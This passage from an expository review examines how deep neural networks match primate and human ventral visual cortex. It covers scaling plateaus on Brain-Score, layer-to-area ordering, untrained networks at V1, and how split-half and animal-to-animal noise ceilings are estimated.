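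*S* = 0.48 − 0.55 *C*^(−0.16)

and for behaviour it is

*S* = 1 − 1.4 *C*^(−0.06)

where *S* is the score and *C* is the amount of computation spent on training. The second term shrinks as *C* grows, so the first number in each formula is the score that the networks approach. Neural fit levels off at 0.48, less than half of what a perfect model would reach. Behavioural fit has no limit below 1.

The exponents imply that ten times more computation closes about 31% of the remaining gap to 0.48 in neural fit, and about 13% of the remaining gap to 1 in behaviour. Behaviour keeps improving, but so slowly that halving its remaining gap would take about 100,000 times more computation. The curve's prediction of near-perfect behaviour at large scale is therefore a very long extrapolation, and Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold outside the range they tested.

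Adding training images improved the fit more than enlarging the network. For the best overall fit to neural and behavioural data, the estimated best use of a tenfold increase in computation is about five times as many images and a network about twice as large. Training on handwritten digits added almost nothing, and training on photographs of places added less than training on photographs of objects. Scaling improved the fit to behaviour most, then IT, V4, V2 and V1, so the gains were larger for areas further along the ventral stream.

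Gokce and Schrimpf found that neural fit rose with accuracy and then flattened, whereas Linsley and colleagues found a steady decline in IT. Linsley's group included networks with an accuracy of about 85%, some of them trained on much more than ImageNet, so a decline might begin only beyond the range that Gokce and Schrimpf covered. The 2026 study by Gokce and colleagues is evidence against a general decline. It added large published networks such as DINOv3 and CLIP, which followed the same flattening curves, and among networks trained on labelled photographs, the more accurate ones still had a slightly better average fit. But that average covers many areas and kinds of recording, so it could hide a drop in IT alone. Overall, there is strong evidence for a plateau and suggestive evidence for a decline, but only in IT.

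The 2026 study also found that scores levelled off in all eight data sets it tested, three from electrodes in macaques and five from human fMRI, EEG and MEG. Scores differed widely between designs after little training but converged after a lot of it. CORnet-S, for example, had one of the best average fits when training images were few, but transformers caught up and could overtake it when images were plentiful. Building the ventral stream's structure into a network seems to reduce the need for training data more than it raises the final score.

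To try to get past the plateau, Gokce and colleagues continued training some networks on neural recordings as well as on ImageNet, applying the neural training to the layer they had assigned to each area. A small transformer's average fit rose only from 0.529 to 0.535, while its ImageNet accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. Training on later visual areas helped more than training on early ones, and the convolutional networks gained little or nothing.

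The largest gains came from the regression that links a layer to the brain. Using more images to fit the regression weights, with the network unchanged, raised scores steadily in every data set. A mapping that first selects the useful parts of a layer, and shares that selection across subjects, raised the score on one set of macaque recordings from 0.80 to 0.85 with a tenth as many weights. These gains are larger than most differences between well-trained networks. A Brain-Score therefore depends heavily on the amount of neural data used to fit the regression, and two scores are comparable only if they come from the same recordings and the same mapping.

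### AlexNet against the leaders of 2025

If the networks that score best on Brain-Score are better models of the ventral stream in general, they should also match other brain data better. Torres Diaz and Alvarez (2025) tested this in a conference paper, *Ventral Stream Responses to Inanimate Objects are Equally Aligned with AlexNet (2012)*, using fMRI responses from ten people who had viewed 72 inanimate objects on white backgrounds. The test is demanding because the strongest division in the higher visual areas is between animate and inanimate things, and all the objects were inanimate. A network therefore has to capture finer differences, such as those between household objects.

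The researchers tested the five networks with the highest neural scores on Brain-Score in April 2025, the top five for each of V1, V4 and IT, and DINOv2, a large network trained without labels. They compared each network's scores with AlexNet's, using RSA without reweighting. To avoid inflating the scores, they chose each network's best layer using half of the participants and scored it on the other half.

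No network beat AlexNet in early visual cortex or the two higher regions, and AlexNet was significantly better in most comparisons. In the region furthest forward, every network left much of the reliable variation unexplained.

This result differs from Brain-Score's, which ranks these networks far above AlexNet. One possible explanation, given by Torres Diaz and Alvarez, is that Brain-Score uses a regression to pick out a layer's useful features, while unweighted RSA counts all features equally. They suggest repeating the test with reweighting. The choice of pictures is another possible explanation. They note that AlexNet had no such lead in a much larger comparison, published by Conwell and colleagues in 2024, which used the Natural Scenes Dataset, whose photographs include people and animals as well as objects. A test with 72 isolated objects cannot show which network is the best model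 of vision in general, but it does show that a high rank on Brain-Score does not carry over to every species, image set and method.

### Why very different networks score alike

Conwell and colleagues also found that networks of very different design predicted the higher visual areas about equally well. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, had reached the same conclusion in a smaller study that separated network design, training and fitting to brain data as possible sources of a good match.

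The study used nine convolutional networks with 8 to 201 layers and 1.2 to 138 million weights. The least accurate, AlexNet, left the correct label out of its top five guesses for 20.9% of ImageNet photographs. The most accurate, Inception-ResNet-v2, did so for 4.9%, about the human rate. The brain data were fMRI responses from 24 people who viewed 62 pictures of faces, bodies, objects and places.

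The researchers reduced each layer's activations to 100 components and weighted each component so that the distances between pictures came as close as possible to those in human IT. They then combined the layers of a network in the same way. They always tested the results on people and pictures not used for fitting.

Networks trained on ImageNet explained 57% more of the reliable variance than networks with random weights, and fitting increased the explained variance by 124%. After both steps, all nine networks matched human IT about equally well. A network's number of processing steps did not correlate significantly with its match to IT (*r* = 0.20, *p* = 0.61). In both shallow and deep trained networks, the best single layer was between half and three quarters of the way through. The same networks could also match V1 when the fitting gave more weight to their early layers.

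Before fitting, the networks' best layers differed considerably in how well they matched IT. Storrs and colleagues conclude that training on ImageNet gives a network many of the features IT uses, but in the wrong proportions, and that fitting corrects the proportions. This may also help explain the AlexNet result of 2025, because unweighted RSA measures both the features and their proportions. Sixty-two pictures and noisy fMRI could hide modest differences between the nine networks, so "equally well" here means that this data set could not separate them.

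The networks may score alike because they learn much the same things. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) broke the activations of many networks into dimensions, each a pattern of variation across images, and asked which dimensions recur in networks with different designs, tasks and training images. The recurring dimensions also matched human fMRI responses best. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions preserved nearly all of its similarity to the brain.

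*Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (2026) compares 162 networks and reports that, in macaque recordings too, those with more widely shared dimensions predicted IT activity better (*r* = 0.74). The paper suggests that shared dimensions reflect the structure of the visual world, which shapes both brains and networks. If that is right, most of what Brain-Score measures is common to all competent networks, and the small differences that decide the ranking come from what they don't share.

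## Whether layer order holds in deeper, untrained and differently trained networks

Brain-Score uses each network's best layer for each area regardless of its depth, so a network could rank high even if its best layer for V4 came after its best layer for IT. The evidence that layers match visual areas in order has come mostly from AlexNet and similar networks, which stack a modest number of layers one after another. Tests of deeper networks, networks trained on other tasks and networks with random weights show how much the order depends on that design and on training.

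### The brain hierarchy score

Nonaka, Majima and colleagues (2021), in *Brain hierarchy score*, turned layer order into a single number and calculated it for 29 networks trained on ImageNet. They used fMRI recordings from three people who viewed 1,250 photographs, 1,200 for fitting and 50 for testing. They numbered the visual areas 1 to 5: V1, V2, V3, V4 and one combined region for higher visual cortex.

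The score averages the correlations from a decoding analysis and an encoding analysis. In the decoding analysis, the researchers predict the activation of each network unit from the voxels of one area at a time and label the unit with the area that predicts it best. They then calculate the rank correlation, across units, between the unit's layer number and the number of its best area. In the encoding analysis, they predict each voxel from one layer at a time, label it with the layer that predicts it best, and correlate the area numbers with the layer numbers. A correlation of 1 would mean that the labels always rise with depth, and a correlation near 0 would mean that every layer has much the same mixture of labels.

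To compare networks of different depth, they use the first layer, the last layer and three random layers in between, and average the score over 10,000 such picks. In a network built from blocks, only the output of each block counts as a layer. They sample 1,000 units per layer and leave out the roughly 43% that no area predicts better than chance.

Decoding provides information that the usual regression from network to brain can miss. For each voxel, the encoding analysis used only the 500 units that correlated best with it, and most units never contributed to any prediction. Decoding instead labels units sampled from the whole layer.

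The table shows the scores of nine of the 29 networks.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Brain hierarchy score |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-S | 63% | 0.43 |
| AlexNet | 57% | 0.42 |
| VGG-16 | 71% | 0.38 |
| ResNet-18 | 70% | 0.38 |
| DenseNet-169 | 76% | 0.27 |
| Inception-v1 | 70% | 0.26 |
| NASNet-Large | 83% | 0.17 |
| ResNet-152-v2 | 78% | 0.14 |
| Inception-v4 | 80% | 0.10 |

When the researchers predicted one person's voxels from the other people's brains instead of from a network, the score was 0.59, which they treat as an upper limit. AlexNet reaches about 70% of that limit and ResNet-152-v2 about a quarter.

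Across the 29 networks, the score fell as recognition accuracy rose (*r* = −0.73). In the same fMRI data, however, the more accurate networks predicted individual areas better (*r* = 0.76 for V4 and 0.68 for higher visual cortex). The accurate networks therefore contain useful features for each area, but these features are less clearly ordered by layer depth than AlexNet's.

### Which design features go with a high score

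The networks with fully connected layers before the output, AlexNet and the VGG family, scored about three standard deviations higher than the rest. Networks scored lower if they had skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, or branches, which apply filters of several sizes side by side. Nonaka and colleagues suggest that skip connections carry V1-like features into deep layers, and that branches put units suited to different areas into the same layer. Even in these networks, the last layer matched higher visual cortex best.

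These features tend to occur together in published networks, so the researchers also trained their own variants of a few designs, changing one feature at a time. Adding skip connections or branches to AlexNet lowered its score only from 0.42 to 0.41. Deepening a VGG-style network from 8 to 37 layers raised its score from 0.40 to 0.46, although the deeper published networks had scored lower. AlexNet scored best with two fully connected layers, and adding two to a ResNet-style network raised its score from 0.38 to 0.41. Widening the filters of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each unit covered more of the image, also raised its score.

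The researchers conclude that a single path through the network and broad spatial integration are critical. Their experiments support spatial integration better than the single path, since skip connections and branches made almost no difference when added on their own. None of the changes comes close to explaining the gap between AlexNet and ResNet-152-v2. Among the published ResNets, the score is 0.37 at 34 layers and 0.19 at 50, but these two networks also differ in block design.

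### Fourteen networks and seven sets of pictures

A network can have a low brain hierarchy score and still show the layer order. *Limits to visual representational correspondence* (Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam, 2021) compared 14 networks with fMRI data from three experiments. Participants saw blocks of pictures from one category, such as cars or faces, and the researchers averaged the responses over each block. This gives a much stronger signal than single pictures do, but eight categories make only 28 pairs to compare with RSA.

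For each person, the researchers found the best-matching layer for each of six areas, from V1 to two object regions at the top of the ventral stream. They then tested whether the layer number rose from area to area. The table shows how many networks passed this test.

| Experiment and pictures | Participants | Networks with a significant order, of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 1: ordinary objects | 6 | 10 |
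| 1: brightness and contrast equalised | 6 | 11 |
| 2: ordinary objects | 10 | 13 |
| 2: fine detail only | 10 | 13 |
| 2: coarse detail only | 10 | 8 |
| 3: ordinary objects | 6 | 8 |
| 3: artificial shapes | 6 | 8 |

The count for ordinary objects varies from 8 to 13 between experiments, so a network that fails with six participants may have failed because there was too little data. Seven networks passed every time: AlexNet, VGG16, GoogLeNet, ResNet-18, ResNet-50, SqueezeNet and CORnet-S. GoogLeNet is another name for Inception-v1, to which Nonaka and colleagues gave a brain hierarchy score of only 0.26. Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam tested whether the best layer for a whole area tends to get deeper, while the brain hierarchy score also falls when single units or voxels within a layer or area scatter widely.

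Networks showed the layer order more often than they fully captured the visual areas. An area counted as fully captured when a layer agreed with it as well as the participants agreed with one another. Some networks fully captured V1 to V3 for ordinary objects. None did so for the two object regions, where the best layer captured about 60% of the variance that a perfect model could explain. Faces and bodies produced very different patterns in these regions but similar ones in the deep layers. With artificial shapes, no network fully captured even V1 or V2, although eight still showed the order. The order depends on how well a network's layers fit relative to one another, so it can hold even when all of them fit poorly.

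### One design trained on 23 tasks

The published networks differ in design, accuracy and training, so researchers need networks of the same design, trained differently, to isolate the effect of training. The Taskonomy project trained 23 copies of ResNet-50 on the same images, each for a different task, such as naming objects, classifying scenes, estimating depth or marking edges.

Cadena, Willeke and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*, compared these networks with 342 single neurons in V1 and 202 in V4 from two macaques, after leaving out unreliable neurons. The monkeys saw about 10,000 greyscale photographs once each for fitting, and 75 others 40 to 55 times each for testing.

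The method had to separate what a layer computes from how much of the image its units cover. Changing the image scale can change which layer best matches V1, as it did in VGG-19, so the researchers used held-out images to choose the scale for each model. They also fitted each neuron using features from a single position in the image, so the regression could not build a larger receptive field by combining neighbouring positions.

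V1 fitted best at an early layer in all the networks, and in most of them V4 fitted best at a deeper one. V1 and V4 fitted best at the same layer in an untrained ResNet-50 and in the networks trained to detect edges, to solve jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, or to find vanishing points, where parallel lines appear to meet.

The layer order must depend on what the weights have learned, because it appeared in some copies of the network and not in others, although all the copies have the same layers, filter sizes and pooling. Training does not always produce the order, since three of the trained networks lacked it. The design may still contribute to the order in studies that keep the image at one scale, because receptive fields grow with depth whether or not a network is trained. Cadena and colleagues removed most of this effect by adjusting the scale.

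The choice of task mattered much more for V4 than for V1. The networks trained to classify scenes and objects predicted V4 best (*r* = 0.412 and 0.409), while the network trained on edges did no better than the untrained one. For V1, tasks as different as labelling the regions of a photograph and estimating depth did almost equally well, at about 0.69. This suggests that a network needs training on something like recognition before its deeper layers acquire the features that V4 uses. But even the best network explained only 12.5% of the explainable variance in V4, compared with 49.6% in V1, so it is uncertain exactly which layer fits V4 best.

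Training also mattered in other studies. Nonaka and colleagues' AlexNet scored 0.03 with random weights, and across the 29 designs the untrained and trained scores were almost uncorrelated (*r* = 0.05). Güçlü and van Gerven had also found no gradient in networks with random weights.

*Improving Unsupervised Task-driven Models of Ventral Visual Stream via Relative Position Predictivity* (2025) describes a ResNet-18 trained without labels to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same picture. Adding a second task, in which the network had to work out where one quarter of a picture lay relative to another, generally improved the fit to macaque V1, V2, V4 and IT. The second task is close to the jigsaw task, which on its own gave V1 and V4 the same best layer. The comparison of whole networks keeps only the highest score among the layers, so the improvement does not show whether the best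 layers for the four areas came in the right order.

### Untrained networks at V1

Several studies have reported that random weights match V1 as well as trained ones do, or better. Leutenegger (2026), in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, tested this with a small network of three convolutional and two fully connected layers. The trained version learned ten categories from 8,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels. The brain data were fMRI responses from three people who viewed 720 photographs of objects once each.

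*Cross-Species RSA Reveals Conserved Early Visual Alignment but Divergent Higher-Area Rankings* (Leutenegger, 2026) then compared the same network with macaque recordings. The table gives the rank correlations between the network's distances and the brain's, with each area matched to a layer fixed in advance. LOC is the lateral occipital complex.

| Area | Human, untrained | Human, trained | Macaque, untrained | Macaque, trained |
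|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0.053 | 0.022 | 0.178 | 0.156 |
| V2 | 0.029 | 0.012 | 0.152 | 0.196 |
| V4 | | | 0.038 | 0.037 |
| LOC | −0.003 | 0.008 | | |
| IT | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.102 | 0.072 |

The human values are tiny. A correlation of 0.053 explains only 0.3% of the variance in the ranks. An earlier version of the human analysis gave similarly small values, 0.076 for the untrained network and 0.034 for the trained one. Noise is part of the reason, since one person's V1 distances correlated at only 0.051 with the average of the other two. *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (Leutenegger, 2026) also reports that the average brightness of each photograph, a single number, scored 0.054.

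The macaque correlations are higher, but neither network is consistently ahead. The untrained one is slightly ahead in V1 and IT, the trained one is ahead in V2, and they tie in V4. These values come from one training run. Scores cannot be compared between V2 and V4, because the monkeys saw textures in one set of recordings and objects in the other. The small network is a poor model of IT with or without training. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored about 0.25 in IT.

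Leutenegger's later work removed most of the untrained network's advantage in human V1. The trained network had learned from 32-pixel images but had been compared with V1 using 224-pixel images. When the comparison used 32-pixel images, the trained network scored 0.046 and the untrained one 0.045.

The other cause is the way researchers normalise fMRI data before using RSA. Some voxels respond more strongly than others to every picture, so all the response patterns share a common profile. If the profile stays in the data, the distance between two pictures depends largely on how strongly each one drives V1. The untrained network's distances also depend heavily on overall response strength, more than the trained network's do, which raises its score. Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, found that subtracting the scanning session's average profile cut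 the untrained network's lead from 0.030 to 0.005.

Leutenegger then repeated the test on the Natural Scenes Dataset, with eight people and 515 photographs. With that data set's standard normalisation, the untrained network did not lead in any of 28 versions of the RSA analysis. With unnormalised data it led by 0.116, but this lead disappeared once the analysis removed the effect of response strength. In the first data set, the untrained network still has a small lead when the analysis uses Euclidean distances.

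Ridge regression is not affected by the shared profile, because it fits a separate constant for each voxel. With this method, the trained network did better than the untrained one in both data sets, and in all eight people in the larger one. In one version of the analysis, the median correlation for V1 voxels was 0.395 for the trained network and 0.342 for the untrained one. Simple measures of local brightness and contrast did better than either of these small networks, at 0.417. Training therefore improves the match to V1, but random filters already achieve most of it.

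A network can also match V1 well without its layers following the order of the visual areas. When Leutenegger selected the best layer for each area in the human data, the untrained network's best layer for V1 was the first fully connected layer, near the end of the network. That layer scored 0.102, almost twice as high as the first convolutional layer. The trained network's best layer was the first convolutional layer for V1 and V2, and the fully connected layer for LOC and IT. Only the trained network had the usual order, though the scores are so low that this is weak evidence by itself.

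### When brain activity replaces a layer

All these tests measure how much a layer and an area vary together. In *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, Nicholas Sexton and Bradley Love instead fed human brain activity into VGG16 in place of a layer's own activity. Activity from every area, even V1, worked best when fed into late layers.

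Sexton and Love found the same with macaque recordings. The monkeys' pictures did not fit the network's categories, so they could not score correct answers. Instead, they measured how closely the network's output when driven by the recordings resembled its output when given the picture. For both V4 and IT, the resemblance was closest at late layers. The standard Brain-Score regression on the same recordings gave the usual order, with V4 matching an earlier layer than IT, so the difference comes from the test, not the data.

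Sexton and Love also checked the objection that late layers do best only because errors have fewer layers left in which to grow. When they added random noise to the activity of different layers, later layers reduced it. They also fed in a compressed version of the pictures instead of brain data, and this worked best at the earliest layers, so the test can detect an early match. These checks make the objection much weaker but do not rule it out, because the errors of a mapping fitted to noisy brain data are not random noise, and the network may handle them less well.

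Sexton and Love attribute their result to feedback. They divided the macaque recordings from V4 and IT into 10-millisecond steps and tested whether earlier activity in one area helped to predict later activity in the other. For overall firing rates, V4 predicted IT first. For the information that could drive the network to the right output, IT predicted V4 first. This is consistent with V4 responding first to local features and receiving information about the object from IT shortly afterwards. Most of the variation in V4 would still come from the image, and regression and RSA mainly measure that variation. The macaque recordings did not include V1, so the evidence that V1 also receives object information rests on fMRI, which is too slow to separate the first response from later feedback.

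## The ceiling: repeated measurements of one animal, or agreement between animals

Layer order depends only on how the layers of one network compare with each other. Judging how closely any layer matches a visual area also requires knowing the highest attainable score, called the ceiling. The ceiling is below a correlation of 1 because a neuron's response to the same picture varies from one viewing to the next. Researchers can set it by how well repeated measurements of the same neurons agree, or by how well one animal's responses predict another's. On the macaque V4 and IT recordings that Yamins and colleagues introduced in 2014, and that Brain-Score later adopted, the best networks score far below the first ceiling but close to the second.

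### The split-half ceiling

The two monkeys in Brain-Score saw each image about 50 times. Schrimpf and colleagues split these showings in half and, for each recording site, correlated the responses in one half with those in the other across images. The noise differs between the halves but the response to the image should not, so a high correlation means the site responds reliably.

Each half contains only about 25 showings, though, and an average of 25 is noisier than an average of 50. The Spearman-Brown correction estimates how well the full data would agree with a second recording of the same size:

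corrected *r* = 2*r* / (1 + *r*)

The formula dates from 1910. Altan, Morgan and colleagues (2025) use it for the same purpose in *Correction*, an erratum to an fMRI study. If the two halves correlate at 0.69, the corrected correlation is 0.82.

The formula follows from how averaging reduces noise. Let *S* be the variance of a site's true responses across images, and let *N* be the variance that noise adds to an average of 50 showings. An average of 25 showings has twice as much noise variance, so the two halves correlate at *S*/(*S* + 2*N*). Putting this into the formula gives *S*/(*S* + *N*), which is the expected correlation between two averages of 50.

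Schrimpf and colleagues calculated their ceilings of .892 for V4 and .817 for IT this way. In 2018, the best network for each area reached about three quarters of that area's ceiling.

Even these fractions slightly overstate how well the networks match the recordings. The corrected correlation describes the agreement between two noisy measurements, but a network's activations contain no measurement noise. A perfect network would therefore correlate with the recordings at √(*S*/(*S* + *N*)), the square root of the corrected value. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, point out that researchers often overlook the square root and treat a limit on explained variance as a limit on correlation. Schrimpf and colleagues describe their ceilings as corrected correlations and mention no square root. The table shows how much the square root changes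 the results.

| | V4 | IT |
|---|---|---|
| Best network score in 2018 | .672 | .606 |
| Corrected split-half correlation | .892 | .817 |
| Score as a share of it | 75% | 74% |
| Square root of the corrected correlation | .944 | .904 |
| Score as a share of the square root | 71% | 67% |

Squaring the values in the last row gives about 51% of the explainable variance in V4 and 45% in IT. These are close to the 52% and 48% that HMO reached in 2014, though the two studies used different selections of images and V4 sites.

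The ceiling also depends on which recordings researchers keep. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* uses newer IT recordings from two macaques and does take the square root. Its median ceilings are 0.71 for one monkey and 0.83 for the other, so a perfect model of IT would score 0.12 lower in the first monkey only because its recordings are noisier. These medians cover only channels with a split-half reliability above 0.3, which were 157 of 320 in one animal and 141 of 256 in the other. Bao and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.4 for their recordings from V1, V2 and V4. Dropping unreliable sites raises the ceiling, so ceilings from different data sets are hard to compare.

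Maier and colleagues examined a further problem with the split-half method, which counts every difference between showings as noise. A monkey may respond differently to an image once it is familiar, and recording conditions may shift between sessions. A model could in principle predict some of these changes, but they lower the agreement between the halves, so the method puts the ceiling too low. The error shrinks in proportion to the number of showings. With 50 showings it is probably small, although they tested their results on fMRI, EEG and simulated data, not electrode recordings. When only a lower estimate of the ceiling is available, they advise reporting a range, from the raw score to the score divided by that estimate. For DenseNet-169, the best network for IT, the range would be .606 to .67.

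### Another monkey in place of the network

Schrimpf and colleagues doubted that the split-half ceiling was the right target. It limits how well anything can predict the recorded neurons in the recorded monkeys, and it may be unreasonable to expect one model to match the peculiarities of every monkey. They thought a better ceiling would reflect the consistency of an average monkey, leaving out individual differences, but they could not estimate it directly with only two monkeys. Their behavioural benchmark had less of this problem because its ceiling of .497 came from the pooled answers of many people. The best network reached .389, or 78% of that ceiling.

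Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, estimate agreement between animals by treating one animal as if it were the network. To predict monkey B from monkey A, they split each monkey's showings into halves. They fit a regression on the training images, using only the first halves, that predicts responses at B's sites from responses at A's. They then apply it to A's responses to the test images and correlate the predictions with the second half of B's responses.

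This raw correlation is too low, because both monkeys' recordings are noisy. B's noise can be measured by correlating the two halves of B's responses to the test images, which gives the consistency of B. A's noise makes the predictions themselves unstable. To measure that, Feather and colleagues fit the regression again on the second halves and correlate its predictions with those of the first regression, which gives the consistency of the mapping. The animal-to-animal ceiling is then

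raw correlation / √(consistency of the mapping × consistency of B)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the raw correlation is 0.45, the consistency of the mapping is 0.80 and the consistency of B is 0.70. The ceiling is then 0.45 / √(0.80 × 0.70) = 0.60.

If A's true responses predict B's true responses at 0.60, noise in B multiplies the correlation by √0.70, or 0.84, lowering it to 0.50. Noise in A then multiplies it by √0.80, or 0.89, lowering it to 0.45. The formula divides by both factors to recover the 0.60. This assumes that correlations multiply in this way, which Feather and colleagues justify for Gaussian noise and for reliable neurons. For very unreliable neurons, the two halves can correlate negatively, and then the square root may not exist.

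A network layer takes the place of monkey A in the same formula. Its mapping is usually more consistent, because its activations do not change from one showing to the next. If the raw correlation is 0.42 and the consistency of the mapping is 0.86, the network's corrected score is 0.42 / √(0.86 × 0.70) = 0.54. This is far below the score of 1 for a perfect prediction of B, but it is 90% of the 0.60 that another monkey achieves. In explained variance, the network reaches 81% of the other monkey's score, because the squared correlations are 0.29 and 0.36.

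Feather and colleagues also apply the Spearman-Brown correction to both consistencies. The raw correlation still comes from half of the showings, so the correction makes the result somewhat too low. In the example, the consistencies would become 0.89 and 0.82, and the ceiling would fall from 0.60 to 0.53. The network's score falls by a similar proportion, so most of the error cancels when the score is divided by the ceiling.

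Each site in B gets its own corrected value, and the ceiling is the median over sites. With several animals, researchers can compute the ceiling for every pair, or they can hold out one animal as the target and predict its responses from the pooled neurons of all the others. Pooling helps when each animal contributes few neurons. It makes no difference for the V4 and IT recordings, which come from two monkeys, because holding one out leaves only one to predict from.

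The same idea works for RSA without regression. Researchers correlate the distances between images in animal A with those in animal B, then divide by the square root of the product of each animal's agreement with itself. This gives one value per animal, whereas regression gives one per site.

### The NeuroAI Turing Test

Feather and colleagues argue that a model of the brain must do more than behave like a human, since two systems can behave alike and work differently inside. Their NeuroAI Turing Test also requires the model to differ internally from a brain by no more than one brain differs from another.

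The formal version compares the distances between every pair of animals with the distances between the model and each animal. Researchers can choose the distance measure, statistical test and significance level. The model passes if the test finds no significant difference between the two sets, and if the model's distances are not systematically larger, or otherwise different, on a summary such as the mean or median. A model of the whole brain must also pass on behaviour, but researchers can test a model of a single area, such as IT, on that area alone.

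Feather and colleagues want papers to report how well brains predict each other in the main text, alongside the split-half ceiling. A network might fall short of both ceilings, reach only the animal-to-animal one, or pass that one but still fall short of the split-half ceiling, and these results call for different next steps.

Agreement between animals can also help to interpret a network's match to IT. Some critics have argued that networks predict IT largely by responding to image backgrounds. Feather and colleagues reply that IT neurons also carry information about much besides the object's category. If one monkey's IT predicts another's partly through the background, a network's doing the same does not count against it. The reply is reasonable, but to support it researchers would have to show that backgrounds contribute about as much to the agreement between monkeys as to the agreement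 between monkey and network.

### Ninety per cent on the V4 and IT recordings

According to Feather and colleagues, networks seem to reach about 90% of animal-to-animal agreement on the IT recordings that Brain-Score uses. They illustrate this with a feedforward network inspired by ResNet-18, scored at several time points in the response and with regressions of different complexity. They conclude that the field has nearly exhausted this benchmark and should move to new ones instead of pursuing small gains on it.

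Networks come close to the animal-to-animal ceiling in mouse visual cortex, at nearly 90%, and in the medial entorhinal cortex of rodents, a region involved in navigation. They fall far short of it in the dorsomedial frontal cortex of monkeys, and a clear gap also remains in human auditory fMRI data. Feather and colleagues call data sets with such gaps "frontier" data sets and recommend focusing on them.

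The conclusion about IT is plausible and fits the plateau in Brain-Score results, but the plateau may come partly from the small number of images available for fitting the regression. In the scaling study by Gokce and colleagues, fitting the regression with more neural data kept raising scores. The regression between two monkeys is also limited by the small number of images, so more images might raise the ceiling as well as the networks' scores, and it isn't clear which would rise faster.

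### How much two monkeys can establish

The 90% figure depends on a ceiling estimated from the same two monkeys, which Schrimpf and colleagues considered too few. One monkey has 110 IT sites and the other has 58, so the first monkey's responses must be predicted from only 58 sites, while a network layer has thousands of units. If the 58 sites miss features that both monkeys' IT contains, the estimated ceiling will be too low and a network will seem closer to the true ceiling than it is.

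Maier and colleagues explain this effect geometrically for a related method, in which a regression predicts one person's responses (the target) from those of all the others (the sources). With many images, the estimated ceiling equals the true ceiling multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the target's true responses and the nearest pattern that a weighted sum of the sources' responses can produce. Adding sources can only shrink this angle, which brings the estimate closer to the true ceiling. But each source also adds a weight to fit, and with too few images the regression fits noise and the estimate falls again. In simulated data with a known true ceiling, the estimate levelled off far below it. Maier and colleagues think this may be why networks often score above ceilings of this kind, as in some fMRI studies.

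Feather and colleagues accept that, with limited data, their ceiling is a lower bound on the true agreement between animals, but they attribute this to the data set rather than the test. Researchers can track how agreement changes as they add neurons, images or repeated showings. If it keeps rising, they need more data. If it levels off, the remaining disagreement is probably real variation between individuals. In mouse visual cortex, a larger set of images raised agreement between animals. Extrapolating to more neurons brought agreement towards 1 faster with Neuropixels probes, which record spikes directly, than with calcium imaging, which infers activity from fluorescence.

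This is good advice, and it makes the 90% figure provisional. Without such a curve for the V4 and IT recordings, we can't tell whether networks have reached 90% of the agreement between two monkeys' IT or 90% of the agreement between two small samples of IT.

The strongest evidence that agreement between animals really is limited comes from a larger group. Kar and DiCarlo (2025), in *Inter-individual Variability in Primate Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations*, compared IT in eight macaques that had viewed the same 640 images. They matched neurons one to one between animals, and they also predicted the responses of each animal's neurons from a weighted sum of another's. To interpret the results, they used ResNet-50 units to simulate pairs of animals with known relations. The simulated pairs were identical copies, linear transformations of each other, nonlinear transformations, or a mixture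 of the last two.

Some IT neurons had nearly identical counterparts in other monkeys, but the one-to-one match was incomplete. Regression explained about 60% of the variance between individuals, even after Kar and DiCarlo corrected for limited sampling by extrapolation. They conclude that part of IT is shared by all the animals and that the rest differs by both linear and nonlinear transformations.

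Sixty per cent of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77. If the agreement between monkeys was the same in the older recordings, DenseNet-169, which explained about 45% of the explainable variance, would have reached roughly three quarters of that agreement in variance, or 87% in correlation. This comparison is rough because the monkeys, images and corrections differed, but the result is close to the figure of Feather and colleagues. It also suggests that part of the large gap below the split-half ceiling is variance that one monkey's IT could not predict in another's, at least through a weighted sum.

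Two monkeys are also too few for the statistical half of the NeuroAI Turing Test. With one number per animal, as Feather and colleagues recommend, two monkeys give two distances between animals (A to B and B to A) and two between model and animal. There are only six ways to assign two of these four distances to each group, so even if both model distances are larger than both animal distances, a two-sided permutation test gives *p* = 2/6, or 0.33. No model can fail at the usual 5% level, so the result depends entirely on the comparison of means or medians. Researchers could test across sites instead, but a hundred sites in one monkey provide little information about how much monkeys vary.

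A model is more likely to pass the test when the sample is small, because it passes whenever researchers fail to find a difference. Feather and colleagues respond to a related concern, the limited number of models and animals, by saying that science can only rule models out and that the remaining models should be tested on more data. Newer recordings have made the test harder mostly by adding images. The IT recordings in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations* cover 22,248 images, and those of Bao and colleagues include thousands of units, but both datasets still come from two macaques.

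### Closer to every monkey than the monkeys are to each other

A model can also exceed the animal-to-animal ceiling without any flaw in the data. Suppose a neuron in each of two monkeys has a response made up of two independent parts with equal variance, one shared by both monkeys and one private to each. The two neurons correlate at 0.5, but a model that produces only the shared part correlates with each of them at 0.71. The model predicts each neuron better than the other monkey's neuron does because its output has no private part.

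In general, a model of the part of the responses that the animals share scores the square root of the agreement between them, for the same reason that a noise-free model can exceed the corrected split-half correlation. If the agreement is 0.60, such a model scores 0.77. A network that scores 0.54 then reaches 90% of the other monkey's score but only 70% of the shared-part model's score. Regression narrows this model's advantage over the other monkey, because a weighted sum over many neurons can cancel some of what the animals don't share. How much it cancels depends on the number of neurons from the source animal.

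Feather and colleagues discuss this possibility and compare it to the wisdom of crowds, where the average of many guesses is often better than a typical single guess. They cite studies in which language models' judgements agreed with people's judgements more closely than individual people agreed with one another. They expect the effect to matter most for higher cognition, where individuals differ more. It may also matter in IT, given how much Kar and DiCarlo's eight monkeys differed from one another.

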